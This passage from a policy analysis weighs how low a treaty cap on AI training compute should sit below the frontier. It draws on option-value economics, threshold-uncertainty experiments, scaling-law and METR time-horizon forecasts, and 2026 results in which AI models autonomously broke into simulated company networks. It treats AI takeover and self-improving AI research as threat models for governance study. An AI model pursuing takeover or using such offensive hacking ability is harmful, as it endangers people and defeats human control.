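Delayed harm therefore supports going below the frontier only if doing so would limit the damage from existing models. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would do that by withdrawing the largest models from use. The MIRI draft would leave them running, so its cap on new training would do much less about a danger already on its way. It might still help by keeping chips under monitoring and stopping developers from building more models like them. In Liski and Salanié's model, the retreat is also temporary. If years passed without harm, the argument from delay would support letting training return to the old frontier.

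### Why a cap might go below the frontier

Defenders of a cap can give four reasons for setting it below the current frontier: delayed harm, better methods, later improvement of existing models, and room for cheating. None of these follows from not knowing where the threshold is, which by itself would justify a freeze at most.

*Better methods.* A cap limits compute, but the safety record covers levels of capability, which also rise as training methods improve. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues expect without research restrictions, a model trained next year at today's frontier scale would be more capable than any model tried so far. With a cap 500 times lower, models would take about five years and eight months to match the capability of today's largest, or about fifteen years if research restrictions cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year. This is probably the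 strongest of the four reasons, because better methods loosen a fixed cap every year.

*Later improvement of existing models.* A model's record of safe use covers only what people have done with it so far, and further training, better tools or more computing time per problem can make it more capable. In terms of the basic rule, developers have not yet fully reached the level that today's largest models make possible. A lower cap on new models doesn't address this. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training does more, but it doesn't cover tools that need no training.

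*Room for cheating.* If the legal limit is at the frontier, a developer who secretly uses twice as much compute enters untested territory, and outside estimates of a model's compute can be wrong by that much. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer who exceeded the limit a hundredfold would still be within the range already used, at least with current methods. But a data center the size of Colossus 2 could in principle go from the cap to the frontier, a 500-fold increase, in about four days, so inspectors would still have to watch such sites closely.

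These allowances multiply. For example, three years of threefold annual improvement in methods would require a factor of 27. Allowing a factor of four for later improvement and five for cheating brings the margin to 540, close to the roughly 500-fold gap between the proposed cap and Grok 4. The result depends on the factors chosen, and someone else could choose very different ones, so this calculation does not establish that 500 is the right margin. If restrictions held the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the margin would be about 68, and the cap could be eight times higher.

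### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* separately showed that making an irreversible choice before better information arrives gives up the chance to use that information, a loss that is easy to overlook. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

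Suppose a step has a 75% chance of being safe, which would bring a gain of 4, and a 25% chance of being unsafe, which would bring a loss of 10. Its expected value is 3 − 2.5, or 0.5, so a planner who must decide once and for all should take it. But suppose research during a pause would reveal whether the step is safe. The planner could then take it only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 3. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces this value by less than 2.5.

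The whole advantage of waiting comes from what people learn in the meantime. If taking the step is the only way to find out whether it is safe, as in Diekert's basic model, a pause only delays it. Supporters of a cap would say that researchers can learn a lot about alignment from existing models, while opponents would say that the most important lessons come from more capable ones.

Stopping can also do irreversible harm. People who would have benefited from a delayed medical discovery may die before it arrives, and governments may find it hard to dismantle a large system of controls. The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck similarly argued that money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Option value can therefore support either stopping or continuing. It tends to support the cap when the possible loss is extinction,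 because people could lift a cap later, even with difficulty, but could not undo a takeover.

Two economic models deal with AI directly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity growth but might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not switch back to older methods. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

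Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), shows that such conclusions depend heavily on how regulators learn about harms. If they discover harms only when people use AI in the real world, slower adoption also delays discovery. This generally favors faster adoption, especially if society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

Gans's argument is convincing for harms that people can survive and correct, such as fraud or faulty medical advice. It doesn't apply to an AI takeover, because people would learn from it too late to act. Both threshold models are also about using AI, whereas a training cap limits what developers may build. A policy could follow Gans for existing AI systems and still restrict new ones, as the MIRI draft roughly does.

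### Safety margins in other fields

Regulators in other fields often have to set a limit without knowing exactly where harm begins. Toxicologists' rule for food additives and similar chemicals is to find the highest dose that has no observed harmful effect on animals and divide it by 100. The usual explanation is a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people, and another ten for differences among people. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954, relying more on judgment than on data.

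The largest known training runs used 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so the rule would set a cap of 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, five to ten times MIRI's. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much a hundredfold cut in compute reduces capability.

Critics of the toxicological rule object that the no-effect dose depends on the design of the experiment. A small study is more likely to miss a real effect, so poor evidence can produce a higher limit. Many regulators now prefer to fit a curve to the results at several doses and base the limit on the dose that causes a small, specified effect. Neither method is available for AI takeover, because toxicologists can raise the dose until some of the animals become ill, but no AI training run so far has led to a takeover.

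Earth scientists have used a different rule for planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on human pressure on the environment. In *A safe operating space for humanity* (2009), Johan Rockström and colleagues estimated a range within which each danger might begin and set the boundary at the safe end. For carbon dioxide the range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so they chose 350. The atmosphere already contained 387, so they were asking the world to go back below a level it had passed without a catastrophe. They did so partly because the harm could be delayed, since ice sheets and other slow parts of the climate system take a long time to respond.

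Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute objected in 2012 that six of the nine proposed boundaries had no known global threshold and that the numbers were therefore largely arbitrary. The biogeochemist William Schlesinger worried that a boundary might encourage people to keep doing damage until they reached it.

The first criticism is the more serious one for AI, because the rule works only if experts can agree on a range. Someone who takes Byrnes's estimates seriously would have to put the safe end of that range below a tenth of MIRI's cap, while someone who rejects them could put it at the frontier or above.

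## Experiments with people who share a hidden threshold

The models in the previous section mostly describe where a careful planner should stop. A training cap also requires rivals to stop together, and researchers have tested how well people do this in games played for real money. In most of these games, group members lose nearly everything unless they collectively stay on the safe side of a threshold.

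Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard design in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which must reach €120 by the end. If it does, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reused the 90% version as its baseline, most of the original groups missed the target. Even at a 90% risk, only about half reached it.

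An equal share of the target is €20, so members of a successful group could each keep €20. At a 90% risk of loss, someone who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep only €4. Everyone therefore gains if the group succeeds, but each player gains even more if the others pay. Milinski's players knew exactly where the threshold was but not whether they would lose money if they missed it, and they could not discuss a plan.

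### Hiding the threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made the location of the threshold uncertain and let the players communicate. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each had €11 to buy chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few to reach the threshold, each member lost €15. Each player also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds, each group played once for money.

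When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerized spinning wheel chose it after everyone had bought their chips. All twenty of those groups lost. Sixteen had bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced an 80% to 93% chance of it.

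The cautious choice was to buy every chip, which would have guaranteed the players €30 each, compared with €16 each if nobody bought any. With a fixed loss, the average proposal rose from 152 chips when the threshold was known to 166 when it was hidden, but the average group contribution fell from 151 to 77.

The reason is that a player can lose money by buying a chip that benefits the group. Suppose the group already has between 100 and 200 chips. Another expensive chip costs the buyer €1, pays back €0.05, and lowers the probability of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer is therefore €0.80 worse off, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. If the threshold could lie only within a range of ten chips, the same purchase would lower the risk by ten points and be worth €1.55 to the buyer.

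The incentive reverses when the width of the range equals X/(c − b), where X is the loss from crossing the threshold, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is what the buyer gets back directly. With these stakes, that width is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the range is narrower, players who expect the others to do their part want to do theirs too, which economists call a coordination problem. If it is wider, each player is tempted to let the others pay. *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018), a review of experiments on shared resources, sorts the literature by the same distinction.

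Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges. In total, 500 students took part in the five versions below.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss, out of 10 | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
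| 150 | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30% to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. Players who faced a threshold between 140 and 160 chips mostly knew what to do. Of these players, 69% proposed a group total of exactly 160, which would have made the group safe, and the average pledge was 15 of the 16 chips that each needed to buy. They then bought fewer than 12 on average, and no group reached even 140. When asked afterwards whether they had trusted the others to keep their pledges, 27% answered "very much", compared with 47% in each of the two versions below the dividing line.

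So uncertainty about the threshold makes caution wise for a group but can also make it harder for the members to sustain. Advocates of a low cap rely on the first effect, but the second is a serious problem for any version of their proposal that depends on voluntary restraint. These players cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, whereas estimates of the takeover threshold differ by orders of magnitude.

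### Taking from a shared pool

In an older family of experiments, players decide how much to take instead of how much to pay, which is closer to deciding how large a model to train. In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players* (1990), Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman had groups of five privately request points from a common pool in 30 separate trials. If the requests totaled no more than the pool, everyone got what they asked for. Otherwise nobody got anything. The pool was exactly 500 points in some trials, and could be anything from 250 to 750 or from 0 to 1,000 in others. The players asked for more as the range widened.

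Barrett and Dannenberg list seven later studies of this kind, which broadly agree, but they note that only a very large increase in uncertainty made a clear difference. In one of them, the narrowest range was 495 to 505 and the widest was 220 to 780, and requests rose only when uncertainty was large.

Overestimating the pool seems to be part of the explanation. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) reviews several possible causes. People may take a wider spread as a sign of a higher average, be too optimistic, or judge the pool's size in a self-serving way. If the same holds for AI, developers who are unsure where the danger begins will tend to place it too high.

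But a group can fail even when its members judge the odds correctly. In the Magdeburg games, the players' guesses about the threshold averaged close to the true mean of 150 in every uncertain version. Those groups failed because of their incentives, so teaching people to judge the odds correctly would not have saved them.

### Replications and contrary results

Threshold uncertainty has a weaker effect when people play repeatedly and can see what others have done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people at the University of Western Australia played Milinski's ten-round game with proposals and pledges added. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.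 Dannenberg and colleagues had earlier found 100% and about 42% in the same two versions. They also tested thresholds whose odds the players didn't know, which is closer to the situation with AI, and uncertainty again reduced cooperation.

The chance of safety was only 42% mainly because safety was expensive. Guaranteeing it would have cost these players all their money, so the contribution that maximized the group's expected earnings was only about $107, which gives a 44% chance of safety. The groups contributed $101 on average, while Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that purely selfish players would have contributed about $11. Better cooperation would therefore have reduced the remaining danger only slightly.

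The same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, found a partly contrary result in a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version. Reaching the average threshold took half of the players' money in the cheaper versions and three-quarters in the more expensive ones.

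| Average threshold | Groups reaching it when it was known | Groups reaching it when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens (hidden range 50 to 150) | 100% | 80% |
| 150 tokens (hidden range 100 to 200) | 64% | 28% |

Hiding the lower threshold did not reduce contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to a narrower range than in earlier repeated games. Cost may also matter. In one of the experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg list, more uncertainty raised contributions when the average target was low. The 64% success rate is also a bad sign for a cap, since more than a third of groups failed to avoid crossing a known threshold when avoiding it was expensive.

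Rocha (2019) reports a clearer exception. In a game, 256 Colombian fishers cooperated more when thresholds were uncertain than when they knew the risk, although knowing the risk did more to reduce individual fishing. Rocha concludes that telling people about the uncertainty is more useful than estimating exactly where the threshold lies. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning disasters into success* (2016) describes another experiment in which the threat of a sudden drop in a resource's growth led groups to communicate and cooperate better. A hidden danger can evidently motivate people more than no danger, as Barrett and Dannenberg also found in a separate experiment. People who live off a shared resource may also be better at managing one than students who have just met.

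Hurlstone and colleagues also tested warnings that arrived halfway through the game, a rough parallel to a conditional policy. In the Australian experiment, narrowing the range of possible thresholds from $0–$240 to $84–$156 had no effect. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 42% to 61%, though with ten groups per version this could be luck. Only two of those ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, though this was only $2 more per person than the expected threshold of $120. In the online experiment, the warning also raised the average threshold from 100 tokens to 150. Contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Groups tended to aim for the middle of the range, but a safety margin requires aiming for the safe end.

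### Students and states

The stakes in these games were small. Players in the Australian experiment took home about $20 on average, and nearly all the experiments in this literature used students. Players in the threshold games were generally anonymous and could not punish each other, although those in Hurlstone's repeated games saw everyone's contributions after each round. Governments negotiate for years and can retaliate, which should make cooperation easier.

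Restraint is harder in an AI race for other reasons too. In these games, nobody gains by crossing the threshold, and a player who refuses to contribute keeps at most the money handed out at the start. A developer that trains a larger model may expect to win a market or a military advantage, and may also trust its own precautions to prevent a disaster. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, such a gain raises the net cost of restraint, which narrows the range of uncertainty in which restraint is worthwhile. The games also give every player the same correct odds, while AI developers disagree about whether a threshold exists.

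On the other hand, the loss from an AI takeover could be far larger than the losses in these experiments. If each Magdeburg player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, buying chips could have been in each player's own interest even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that expected a takeover to destroy it might hold back for its own sake, much as Diekert's theory predicts for parties with a lot to lose. The experiments didn't test higher stakes, so they are a better guide to how states would behave if they thought the danger was moderate, or that their own next step would add little to it.

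### Would an agreed limit help?

A legal limit would give everyone a known line, and players in these games usually avoid the loss when they know the threshold. That is because crossing the threshold triggers the loss. Slightly exceeding a cap set far below a hidden danger adds only a little risk, so a developer has much the same incentive to do it as a player has to keep back one chip when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The agreement would therefore have to include a penalty. In the Magdeburg game, a fine of just over €0.95 for each missing chip would have made it worthwhile for even a selfish player to buy all twenty, whatever the others did.

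None of these experiments tests a binding limit that the players agree to set on the safe side of a hidden threshold. Hurlstone's Australian groups adopted a collective target, the average of their proposals, but faced no penalty for ignoring it. When the threshold was hidden, they pledged less than the target and then contributed less than they had pledged.

*Dilemmas, coordination and defection* (Maas, Goemans and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing an enforced rule. In its one-round game about a shared resource, uncertainty about the tipping point made players more likely to destroy the resource, while taxes and fines reduced consumption and prevented its destruction. This is decent evidence that penalties can work when fear of an unknown threshold does not. But laboratory experimenters see every decision and can collect every fine, whereas an AI agreement would need inspectors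 and a way to put pressure on states that refuse to join. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. If a country expects others to join and would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by staying out, joining is in its interest wherever the danger threshold lies.

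## Whether the danger level can be predicted before training

Players in the threshold games knew the range in which the threshold lay and the odds within that range, but AI developers know neither. They can, however, predict some properties of a model before they train it, and they have more than a decade of trends to extrapolate. If those methods could give even a rough estimate of the takeover threshold, a limit could be set just below it, and the case for staying far below the frontier would be much weaker.

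### What scaling laws predict

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, which they kept out of the training data so that a model can't score well by memorizing it.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. In their formula, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the right word a probability of 13.5%. With ten times the compute, the loss would fall to about 1.78 and the typical probability would rise to about 17%.

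According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, a test called hindsight neglect measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

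A scaling law describes models that share a design, a training recipe and a source of data, and its curve shifts if developers change any of these. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla was clearly better across a wide range of tests, although Kaplan's results had suggested using larger models. The loss also doesn't capture much of what post-training adds, including the reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) behind recent gains in mathematics and coding.

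MIRI suggests that reliable predictions might become possible if a halt had frozen methods and data. Regulators could then raise a cap with a better idea of what to expect, but they would still have to choose the first cap without such predictions.

Even with fixed methods, a small drop in loss can bring anything from almost no change to a large gain in a practical ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who measured only whole tasks would see almost nothing and then a sudden jump, although the underlying skill had improved steadily. Measuring the steps would reveal the change earlier, but that requires knowing which steps matter, and nobody has a list of the steps that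 matter for taking control from humans.

### Forecasting test scores

Several researchers have tried to predict test scores directly, without first predicting the loss. David Owen of Epoch AI, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in training compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Dangerous abilities are probably more like the individual tasks, since one skill can improve sharply while the average across many skills stays close to the forecast.

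In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. They used one of the methods to predict that the best AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 81% by then, so the forecast was a little high but useful.

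That forecast was based on models' release dates, not their training compute. A release date reflects everything that improves over time, including compute, methods and data. It is a decent guide to where the whole field is heading, but a regulator can't use it to predict what a model trained under a particular compute cap could do.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), similarly distinguishes forecasting compute from forecasting the ability it produces. The report considers growth in compute fairly easy to forecast, because it has been steady for a decade, and growth in ability harder. Scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but some simple ones have broken down. The report estimates that effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, grows about tenfold a year, and says this could bring linear growth in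 ability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

### How much compute transformative AI might need

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the estimates on biology because there was no such AI to measure. The lowest was the computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, roughly 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 in total. The highest was the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41. Several intermediate estimates used the size of the brain or the genome to guess how large a neural network would have to be and how much training it would need. Weighing all of these, Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about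 2050, and two years later moved that date to about 2040.

The low figure happens to equal MIRI's proposed cap. The largest models have now been trained with nearly a thousand times as much compute without causing a new Industrial Revolution, which counts against the low end, at least with today's methods. The high figure is about 10^14 times the compute of the largest known run. If training compute could keep growing fivefold a year, which is doubtful, developers would reach the high figure in 20 years.

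When compute grows exponentially, even a very wide range of compute estimates translates into a range of a few decades. That is useful for forecasting when transformative AI might arrive, but it doesn't help in setting a treaty limit in FLOP, because the compute estimates still span a factor of 10^17.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the compute needed for a model whose writing could pass as human over a given length, such as that of a scientific paper. Their method uses scaling laws instead of biology. No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess over the lowest possible loss measures how much evidence each word gives that a model, not a person, wrote the text. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100), or about 4.6, units of evidence. That takes about 460 words if the excess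 is 0.01 per word, and about 4,600 if it is 0.001. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to make the excess small enough for the chosen length.

The result is closer to an upper bound than a best guess, because an AI could do scientific work without imitating scientists so exactly. It also concerns human-level work, and the takeover threshold could be above or below that.

### Disagreement about dates

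Forecasters also disagree about dates. Genewein and colleagues think rapid progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. But they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then, and that human-level AI will take longer than a few years.

Others expect much faster progress. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research by itself, less than a year away. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the goal for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

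These forecasts refer to different achievements. AI could automate AI research while it was still worse than a good lawyer or teacher, so someone could without contradiction expect automated research in 2028 and human-level performance in most other jobs many years later. The first date matters more for a cap, because MIRI wants AI development to stop before AI can automate AI research.

Much of the recent shift to earlier dates followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most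 informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from the report that full automation of AI research looked clearly closer. But Davidson thought the case that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence had grown only moderately stronger, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow things down later. Whether progress would keep accelerating probably matters more for locating the threshold than how soon automation arrives. If automation leads quickly to superintelligence, the last safe point is before automation, but if a compute shortage slows progress, the last safe point may be well after it.

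Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, the median forecast may be a poor basis for decisions. The early part of a forecaster's range matters more for a safety limit. Someone whose median forecast is 2050 may still see a substantial chance of the event by 2030, and could support a cap for that reason.

### Time horizons

The most widely used trend in AI ability comes from METR. Its staff pay skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and record how long each task takes them. They then give the same tasks to AI agents and fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

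P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but about every 131 days since 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that the best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

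The trend itself seems solid. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

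Forecasting a year ahead has still been difficult. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November update put it at 27 hours, much closer to the first forecast than the second.

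Scoring either forecast on that basis would be unfair because METR had changed the tasks. It had to, since the old set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the uncertainty range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that any measurement above 16 hours on that set is unreliable. Forecasters may therefore find it hard to tell whether they were right, even after the forecast date has passed.

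Performance also depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's newer tests include work that takes more judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

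The gap is just as clear on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 to 41 times too long for the same models. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Yet Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they also complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Success on real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%.

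The success rate that matters for danger depends on what an AI would be attempting. If a plan to take control needed many steps in a row to succeed without anyone noticing a mistake, the short horizons at 80% success would be reassuring. If an AI could try something often and with little effort, as hackers do, even a low success rate might be dangerous.

### The cyber results of 2026

AI models' hacking ability rose faster in 2026 than the people who test it expected. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

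AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of those runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

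The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The pass-or-fail result also makes the change look more abrupt than it may have been. A network attack takes many steps, like the 100-step task above, and a model that completes most of them still counts as a failure. Between the two Astra models, where AISI could measure more than success, the improvement was large but far smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

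Even so, AISI's staff misjudged how long the test would last, although they had designed it, knew how earlier models had done and had access to the newest ones. People who want to predict the takeover threshold have much less to go on, because they can't build a realistic version of the event and run models through it.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model that arrives a full year ahead of the trend is as capable as one expected from ten times the effective compute. To allow for a surprise of that size, a regulator would need a tenfold margin, not a 500-fold one. The possibility of surprises about the next model therefore gives only modest support to a very low cap. There is more uncertainty about how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous.

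### A trend with no danger point marked on it

Suppose that METR's trend continues from a horizon of 27 hours, and that takeover becomes possible at some particular horizon length. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each of several lengths, at the recent doubling time and at the slower one from the whole record. Nobody has proposed these lengths as estimates of the danger threshold.

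| Horizon at which danger begins | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 6 months | 10 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 months | 17 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 3 years 4 months |
| A hundred working years (200,000 hours) | 3 years 10 months | 6 years 11 months |

Knowing the trend precisely would settle which column applies but not which row, and the rows differ more than the columns. At the faster rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift every date by only about four months, while each tenfold uncertainty about where danger begins adds a year.

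The rows for longer tasks may not be meaningful. Cotra points out that people nearly always divide a year-long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by splitting them among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, but if it mostly did, the first row could matter as much as the last.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A straight line on METR's graph therefore shows only how task length grows, and the ability to take control could rise much faster or slower than task length.

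The second premise of the low-cap argument still holds, but in a narrower form. Developers can predict a good deal about the next model, and a smooth trend gives regulators a fair idea of how quickly they would have to act. This helps with a conditional policy, which needs enough time between the warning and the danger, but regulators can't use it to determine how many FLOP are safe.

The most promising way around the problem is to forecast an earlier, observable milestone. Automated AI research is the obvious candidate, since companies can measure how much of their research AI does, and both MIRI and some of its critics treat it as a point where the nature of progress might change. A government could base its limit on that milestone without knowing where the takeover threshold is. It would need the companies' internal measurements, and METR was not allowed to publish most of these for Anthropic.

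## How well a limit on training compute holds down capability

A cap on training compute holds down capability only to the extent that compute determines what a model can do. With a compute limit, developers know in advance whether a run is legal, and inspectors can check compliance by monitoring the chips, without having to judge the model. Runs that use more compute also cost more. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so few people outside the AI industry would ever come near the proposed cap.

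Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) compares two models that Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, clearly beat Qwen2.5-72B on benchmarks, though it took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth as much. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have banned the weaker model and left the stronger one eligible for approval.

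### How fast the required compute falls

Better methods and better data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although data may account for much of it. Effective compute is the training compute actually used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If training becomes three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches the ability that used to require 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

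The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that also allowed for steady improvement over time. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so it fell 2.8-fold a year, usually rounded to three. The halving time could plausibly have been from 2 to 22 months, which means a fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

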